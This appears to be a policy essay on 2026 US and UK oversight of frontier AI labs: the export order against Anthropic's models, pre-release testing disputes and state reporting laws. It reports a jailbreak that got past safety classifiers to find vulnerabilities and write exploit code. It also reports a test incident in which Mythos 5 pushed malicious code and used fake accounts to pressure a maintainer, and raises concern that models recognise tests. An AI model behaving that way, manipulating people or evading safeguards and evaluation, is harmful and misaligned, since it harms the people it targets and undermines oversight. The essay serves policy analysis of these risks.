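Some critics also regard the voluntary review as a licence in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary than Biden's rules. The Next Web argues that classified tests, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview together act as a barrier to release that companies can't publicly challenge.

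The two clearest examples of the government holding back a model, the export controls on Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, came before the framework existed. They are evidence of what officials will do without agreed rules, and the framework could make such decisions either rarer or more routine. If it contains a deadline and a way to appeal, a lab is better off than OpenAI was in June, but the public can't tell whether it does.

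### From August to December

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and remained so in mid-October. By then OpenAI had released another major model, Astra. Unless a lab or an official tells them, outsiders can't know whether the NSA's director classed such a model as covered, how many of the 30 days the government used, or what the lab changed as a result. This makes it very hard to judge how well the framework has worked.

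CAISI became less independent. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Chris Fall was its newly appointed director when it announced the May agreements, but by November it had no permanent leader. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story.

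A direct line to the White House could help in an emergency, when a tester's warning has to reach someone senior within hours. But because the reporting is informal, there may be no record if a White House aide asks the testers to soften a finding or to look harder at a company the administration dislikes. The FDA's contact with Biogen had a similar weakness, though there the pressure would have come from the company.

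The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, gave labs another body to deal with. Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it also commissioned a study from the President's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

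Stan, citing Bloomberg, noted that participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton said the work would build on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". Clayton and Cairncross are to run a working group on the accord. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

Outside groups saw a chance to influence the task force. Later in October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring labs to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This requirement would cover activity inside the labs that a 30-day pre-release review could easily miss.

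The 120 days, counted from the first meeting, end on 12 February 2027, so in early December the task force was less than halfway through. A lab preparing a launch that month might have had to deal with the NSA about the benchmark, CAISI about testing and Clayton's task force about any incident. The order doesn't establish which of them speaks for the government when they disagree.

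## The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the order stood for 18 days. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the two sides had apparently never agreed what to do if someone found a flaw in them after it.

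### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration already had a poor relationship. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the company received the notice by email a day later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

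The "supply chain risk" label kept the military from using Claude and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) noted that no US business had received the label before. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the label and a wider ban on federal use (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). She struck the label down on 27 August, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But the Pentagon had also labelled the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court upheld that label by two votes to one.

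The Pentagon case went to court, so judges set out its main steps day by day. But anyone reconstructing the June order has to rely on Anthropic's statements, letters that reporters obtained, and unnamed sources who contradict each other.

### What officials knew about Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a group of large companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first.

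Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before the announcement, and it gave the NSA access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). It's unclear how much notice the officials had or whether they received anything in writing.

A briefing didn't always lead to access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the announcement, the cybersecurity agency still couldn't use Mythos Preview, though some other agencies could. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it despite the Pentagon's label.

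Anthropic's contact with the government widened in the following weeks. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and the White House called the conversation "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that in May the company briefed federal agencies' chief information officers and then members of the House Homeland Security Committee.

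Anthropic and the administration then clashed over who else could use Mythos. Anthropic submitted a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 others had access. It did not name them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls, according to SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which relays a *Washington Post* report.

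One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied the links. Anthropic immediately cut off the company's access when the White House asked it to, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advises some caution about this report, because it relied on anonymous sources and the *Post*'s owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, which played a large part in what followed.

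Anthropic may have thought it was informing the government as a courtesy. But once officials had approved 111 names, they probably expected to see the next 50 before those organisations got the model. If this was a misunderstanding, one written sentence about additions to the list could have prevented it.

### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

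In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the launch. It's unclear who gave this approval or what it covered.

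Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of the safeguards. The table lists the messages that followed, as far as they are known from published accounts. All times are Eastern.

| When | From | To | Message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Thursday 11 June, apparently | Amazon | Anthropic | Researchers have found a jailbreak in Fable 5 | Herrera and Nolan |
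| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The same finding, and concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models | Herrera and Nolan, from unnamed sources |
| Friday 12 June | The administration | Amodei | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models | Herrera and Nolan |
| Friday 12 June | Amodei | Senior officials | The jailbreak is narrow, and other models can do the same | Herrera and Nolan, from an unnamed source |
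| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Amodei | Anthropic needs a licence to give foreign nationals access | Anthropic and Reuters |
| Friday 12 June, by 10 pm | Anthropic | Its customers | Both models are offline | Herrera and Nolan |

The accounts conflict on several points. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call already scheduled on another subject. But Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If Politico's source is right, the government was running a second, informal test of a model its own staff had already examined.

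The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday afternoon. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that officials then issued the order reluctantly. Senior officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

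Both descriptions may be partly true, since hours of calls could have included a 90-minute deadline. Amodei may have believed he was disputing the evidence while officials thought he was refusing to act on it. Without an agreed record of the calls, even the meaning of the 90 minutes is uncertain. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the letter, which would mean Anthropic received the demand by about 3:50 pm. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply.

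### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department uses an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Commerce often uses these letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

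The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under export law, giving them controlled technology there is a "deemed export" to their home country. A French engineer in Boston therefore counted as a foreign user, as did Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately, with the threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could perhaps have blocked users who appeared to be abroad, but it could not have distinguished foreign nationals in the United States from other customers there. So Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including the American companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. Its other models stayed available.

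In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters. Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the concern, and the company had to work out that a jailbreak was behind the order. The restrictions applied "until further notice".

Six days later, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick to ask when and "through what channel" anyone had first raised the concern with Anthropic. Their letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether officials had sought a voluntary pause, what would get the order lifted and who would decide. With an agreed escalation path, Anthropic would have known most of the answers before the crisis began.

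### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for this second concern, but they knew of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

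The harder question is whether someone who types a prompt into Fable 5 has received an export. The user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

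Commerce could reply that access gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed export rules exclude object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument also seems to support limiting bulk use more than barring a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet.

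An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little reason for a court to rule on the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He confirmed that it had not gone through an interagency review and said the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. The House members had already questioned the lack of interagency review in June, pointing to an interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technologies.

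Whoever is right about the law, Commerce can act unusually quickly by letter because no review is required. It can impose a worldwide restriction before another agency that knows the model has had a chance to object.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards were supposed to block. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

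On the night of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it seems to have been guessing which document officials had. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Its first statement did not mention the exploit code, but its fuller account on 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), did.

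Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

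Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's method got through this margin but did not reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

Officials had reason to doubt that this settled the matter. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, Nolan reported. On this view, Amazon's results matter less than what someone might achieve next. If one method gets past the safeguards of an unusually capable hacking model, a foreign intelligence service could study that method and look for a better one. Anthropic itself had said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

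The government's worry about foreign military intelligence may also have rested on a suspicion it didn't disclose. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

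Officials may have wanted to protect an intelligence source. But Anthropic was keeping 30 days of customer data from Fable 5 to investigate misuse, and its staff were probably best placed to look for a suspicious account. A lab's liaison and deputy therefore need security clearances. Otherwise, an official will have to choose between revealing a secret and withholding information that might persuade the company.

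Anthropic seems to have been right about this jailbreak, since weaker models easily matched the results. The officials' broader fear was reasonable, but they should have done a quick technical check before taking two models away from every user.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. Talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but contact continued almost daily.

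On Friday 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The public still couldn't use Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had reportedly been told earlier that month to stop publishing its results, so outsiders have only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the tests.

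Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had also changed who spoke to the government on its behalf. Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei, but those of 26 and 30 June to Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer. Brown held several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credits him with much of the work of repairing the relationship. By September Lutnick was saying, "We trust Anthropic."

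Brown's success is decent evidence for having a liaison officials find easy to deal with. It's also worrying, because a company's access to its own market shouldn't depend on whether a cabinet secretary gets along with its chief executive.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Reuters' account in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic described its promises at greater length in a post the same day. The table matches each commitment with the closest promises in that post.

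| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic says it will do | What the published terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and let the government test the new safeguards | How serious a jailbreak must be to count as significant |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give designated agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help, and work towards a common industry standard | How early, and which agencies |
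| Report malicious activity to the government | Notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them | Which office, and within how many hours |

Anthropic also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. Early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the company doesn't say who decides whether a model qualifies.

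Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments use loose terms such as "proactively" and "quickly", which makes reimposition a real risk. If Anthropic reports a jailbreak after two days, it may think it has kept its promise while an official thinks it has broken it. Novartis's promise to the FDA after the Zolgensma affair was easier to check because it set a deadline of five business days.

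Part of the solution may come from a scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic said it would begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also said Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. But a lab has an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, so someone in government would have to check the scores quickly for them to be useful in a dispute.

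### Why weeks of testing did not prevent the order

Fable 5's testers and the officials who restricted it worked in different bodies. UK AISI is part of the British government. CAISI is in the Commerce Department but is separate from Kessler's export-control bureau, and Lutnick signed the letter himself. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce and cited CAISI. He also insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks.

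CAISI's researchers later called the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is odd if CAISI provided the assessment behind the order. The most likely explanation is that nobody asked CAISI to examine Amazon's finding before Lutnick acted, or that its view had little influence on his decision that afternoon. This is an inference, and CAISI could have had concerns that Anthropic left out of its summary.

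Anthropic said it had spent ten weeks working with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies. It didn't name the export-control bureau separately. With so many offices involved, each could have assumed that another was handling the details, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The published accounts also describe no agreed step between a jailbreak report and a ban. Amodei's options on Friday afternoon were to fix the problem at once, withdraw the models or argue. The FDA and Sarepta had similarly few options in July 2025, when Sarepta could only accept or refuse an open-ended halt to shipments of Elevidys.

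A better arrangement would probably have begun with a short note from Anthropic to its liaison at CAISI, sent as soon as Amazon reported the jailbreak, explaining what Amazon had found and why Anthropic thought it minor. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention such a note. Anthropic had at most about two days between the launch and Jassy's call, but the note needed only a few lines. CAISI could then have tried the same requests on other models over the weekend, while Anthropic temporarily blocked requests of that kind. Lutnick could still have issued his order on Monday.

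Whether this would have worked depends on what worried the government. If officials mainly feared the jailbreak, a weekend of tests might well have reassured them, since much the same evidence later helped end the dispute. If the *Post* is right that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable 5 launched, Amazon's report may have been only the final reason for the order. Tests of a safeguard could do little about distrust over partner lists. If Amodei did refuse to fix anything, as Sacks claims, he might have refused a temporary block too.

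The testing may have left the two sides with different expectations. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable, and it saw the failure to find a universal one as a success. Some officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no current model can provide. If the testers and the lab had written down beforehand which findings would justify a pause, officials could at least have judged Amazon's report by agreed criteria.

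Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Dissatisfied, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials in a letter of 3 August what notice a lab would get, how it could present technical evidence and where it could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked how the administration records the changes it asks labs to make, including those it requests informally under threat of export controls.

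In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) worry that a lab that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the administration. But silence would not have protected Anthropic in June, because officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon.

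## When two governments want the same model first

UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026. Less than three months later, Anthropic released an upgrade, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute test it first. The White House wanted American officials to examine new models before British officials did, and that September it emerged that the administration had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to make Britain wait.

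### How UK AISI gets access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a lab share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. In practice, a lab gives the institute access to a snapshot, a version of the model saved before release. The institute tested a snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. It later tested snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research if they worked inside an AI company. AISI describes this as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic", but that phrase doesn't specify how many days the institute gets with each model or whether it can count on seeing the next one.

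In late 2024 the institute also worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the two published their findings. In a joint test, the lab doesn't have to choose which government goes first.

Labs that give governments access learn about weaknesses while they can still fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The public also learns what new models can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was better than its predecessors at hacking puzzles and much better at simulated attacks with many steps. In June 2026 PoliticsHome called this the only independent assessment of Mythos in the world, and said Britain was the only government besides the United States known to have direct access to the model.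 CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so a bank or hospital that wants an official assessment of a new American model will probably have to use Britain's.

UK AISI's testing went wrong in July 2026. The institute had given AI agents internet access for a cyber test, and it discovered that some had acted against real people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). The institute published an incident report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time, and could resume most of its work.

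### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

During that pause, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access abroad. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests.

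METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, did get access for 10 business days. But METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, so its work was no substitute for a British test of the model's hacking abilities.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the previous week, ahead of its release.

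On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official said the White House wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the labs were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

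If that was the policy, it's odd that OpenAI could show GPT-6 Astra to the British before release. Perhaps American testers had already finished with it, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

It's also unclear when the White House made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, dates it to September and says it prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released that model on September 1, so probably either officials asked earlier or Anthropic held the model back before being asked. After the June export order, the company had good reason to be careful about foreigners.

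Three other models had already launched when the request was reported. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026) asked both companies whether they had kept these models from UK AISI, but neither had replied when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* was published. OpenAI is known to have shared one of its autumn models before release, but it is uncertain whether it did the same with Sol and Luna.

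### How Britain got access back

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. According to the *Telegraph*, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, lobbied the Americans privately. On 11 October the newspaper reported that the White House had reversed its position and that labs could again give the institute early access. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the two labs immediately commented.

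Butcher's summary of the *Telegraph* report lists Google DeepMind alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico had named only the latter two, so the request may have been broader than it first appeared. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, so "because they're American companies" is a slightly awkward reason to keep its models from British testers.

The day after the reversal became public, Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London. He said UK AISI would help to shape international technical standards and that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). A law requiring access would give the institute a firmer basis for access than goodwill, but a lab could then face both a British duty to share a model and an American request to withhold it.

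Access resumed within about a month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models on 9 November. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that their system card, the lab's document describing the models' tests, has a section on UK AISI's testing. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), which draws on its pre-release tests. AISI had used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

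The study also covered GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, code-named Derwent, whose developer the institute did not disclose. Presumably the lab agreed to publication on condition that it stayed anonymous. That would be a sensible use of confidentiality terms, because it tells the public what new models can do without revealing the developer to the lab's rivals.

None of these accounts specifies whether American testers now have to finish before the British start. Without a written rule, UK AISI could lose access again as suddenly as it did in September.

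### Should American systems come first?

The White House's concern was reasonable, because every copy of a model outside the lab is another that someone could steal, and agencies need time to repair the flaws the model finds. The July incident gave officials another reason to ask how well UK AISI contained the models it borrowed, although the official quoted by Politico didn't mention it. Private testing had gone wrong in a similar way. Anthropic found four incidents in which a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during tests built by an outside partner.

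But making UK AISI wait did little to keep the technology from foreigners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 went on general release immediately. So the public could use the model while UK AISI could not examine the version with fewer safeguards, which best shows what a successful jailbreak would unlock. American and British agencies also run much of the same software, so if British testers find that a model can break into a common web browser, American agencies need to know too.

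A second tester may also notice things the first one misses. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in Fable 5 after weeks of official testing. The July incident, which nobody at UK AISI planned, also showed how far Mythos 5 would go when it could reach real people.

Anthropic and the institute each investigated that behaviour, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is improved training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognising a test, in which case good results may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Officials benefit from hearing both explanations before a launch. It is unknown how often British testers find a fault that American ones miss, because CAISI's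 results are secret.

Britain has a stronger claim to be warned about a new model than to test it first. Its hospitals and banks will face whatever attacks the model makes possible, and they need time to prepare. But a lab can warn a government without giving it access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI briefed American agencies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. A similar briefing on the day American tests begin would disadvantage the United States very little. It would be less useful than a test, since British officials would have to rely on the lab's description.

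The labs are in a difficult position because they can't keep promises that conflict. Anthropic unsurprisingly sided with the US government, since it risked renewed export controls if it broke its June promises to Washington, while UK AISI had only goodwill to rely on.

A lab in this position can at least avoid promising any government that it will be first. If the American government asks it to wait, the lab can also tell its British liaison that same day, giving the reason and the expected end date. The two governments have to settle the order of testing between themselves, since what a lab tells one does not bind the other.

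### One review after the other, or both together

In a hypothetical example, a lab finishes a model on 28 February and is willing to give each government 30 days with it, the maximum under Executive Order 14409. In that time, American testers would find six serious faults and British testers would find five. Both teams would find two of the same faults, so together they would find nine.

| Order of review | US review | British review | Release | Faults known at release |
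|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1–30 March | 1–30 March | 31 March | 9 |
| US first, and the lab waits for Britain | 1–30 March | 31 March–29 April | 30 April | 9 |
| US first, and the lab doesn't wait | 1–30 March | 31 March–29 April | 31 March | 6 |

Waiting for both reviews delays the release by 30 days. If the lab doesn't wait, it releases the model with three serious faults that only the British reviewers would have found, and learns about them while customers are using it. A lab with a rival close behind will be tempted not to wait. In September the lost findings were probably a bigger risk than the delay, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on schedule, as far as outsiders can tell, and UK AISI missed its turn to review it.

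Reviewing in sequence has one advantage. If the lab fixes the six faults the American team found by the end of March, British testers can check the repairs and spend their time on a version closer to the one people will use. If the reviews run together, both teams will report two of the same faults, and the lab's staff will have to answer both teams' questions in the same month. These drawbacks are fairly small compared with a month's delay.

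A queue also gets longer with each country that joins it. Four 30-day reviews, one after another, would take 120 days, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in 10 other countries.

A staggered start seems better than either extreme. American testers could begin on 1 March and British testers on 15 March, with both finishing on 30 March. The United States would have two weeks alone with the model to look for urgent threats to its own systems. Britain would still have 16 days, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, though METR ran only a few tests. If the Americans found something alarming in those two weeks, they could ask in writing for a short extension and tell the British why, or at least for how long.

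### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement that could cover some of this. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover, among other things, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks on models.

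A promise by labs to disclose risks would not have prevented the September dispute, because a government asked them to hold back. The compact would also need a promise from governments. For example, a government that asks a lab not to share a model with an ally could be required to inform the ally, set an end date for the restriction, and let the lab warn the ally of any serious danger in the meantime. American agreement is far from certain. Trump has argued that the country's AI developers should largely police themselves, and the White House took weeks to restore access for its closest intelligence partner.

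## Reporting duties in law in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic broke no law when it released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to UK AISI first. Labs do have some legal duties to tell governments about their models, in California, the European Union and, from 1 January 2027, New York. Most of these duties concern incidents rather than releases. Neither American law requires a lab to report the theft of its most dangerous model unless the theft leads to serious harm.

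### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

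Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A company that efficiently trained a model that is very good at hacking could stay below the threshold and have no duty to report to California. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of incident count:

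- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

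Only the deception clause lets the state learn about a problem before it causes serious harm. Medical device makers, by contrast, must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody.

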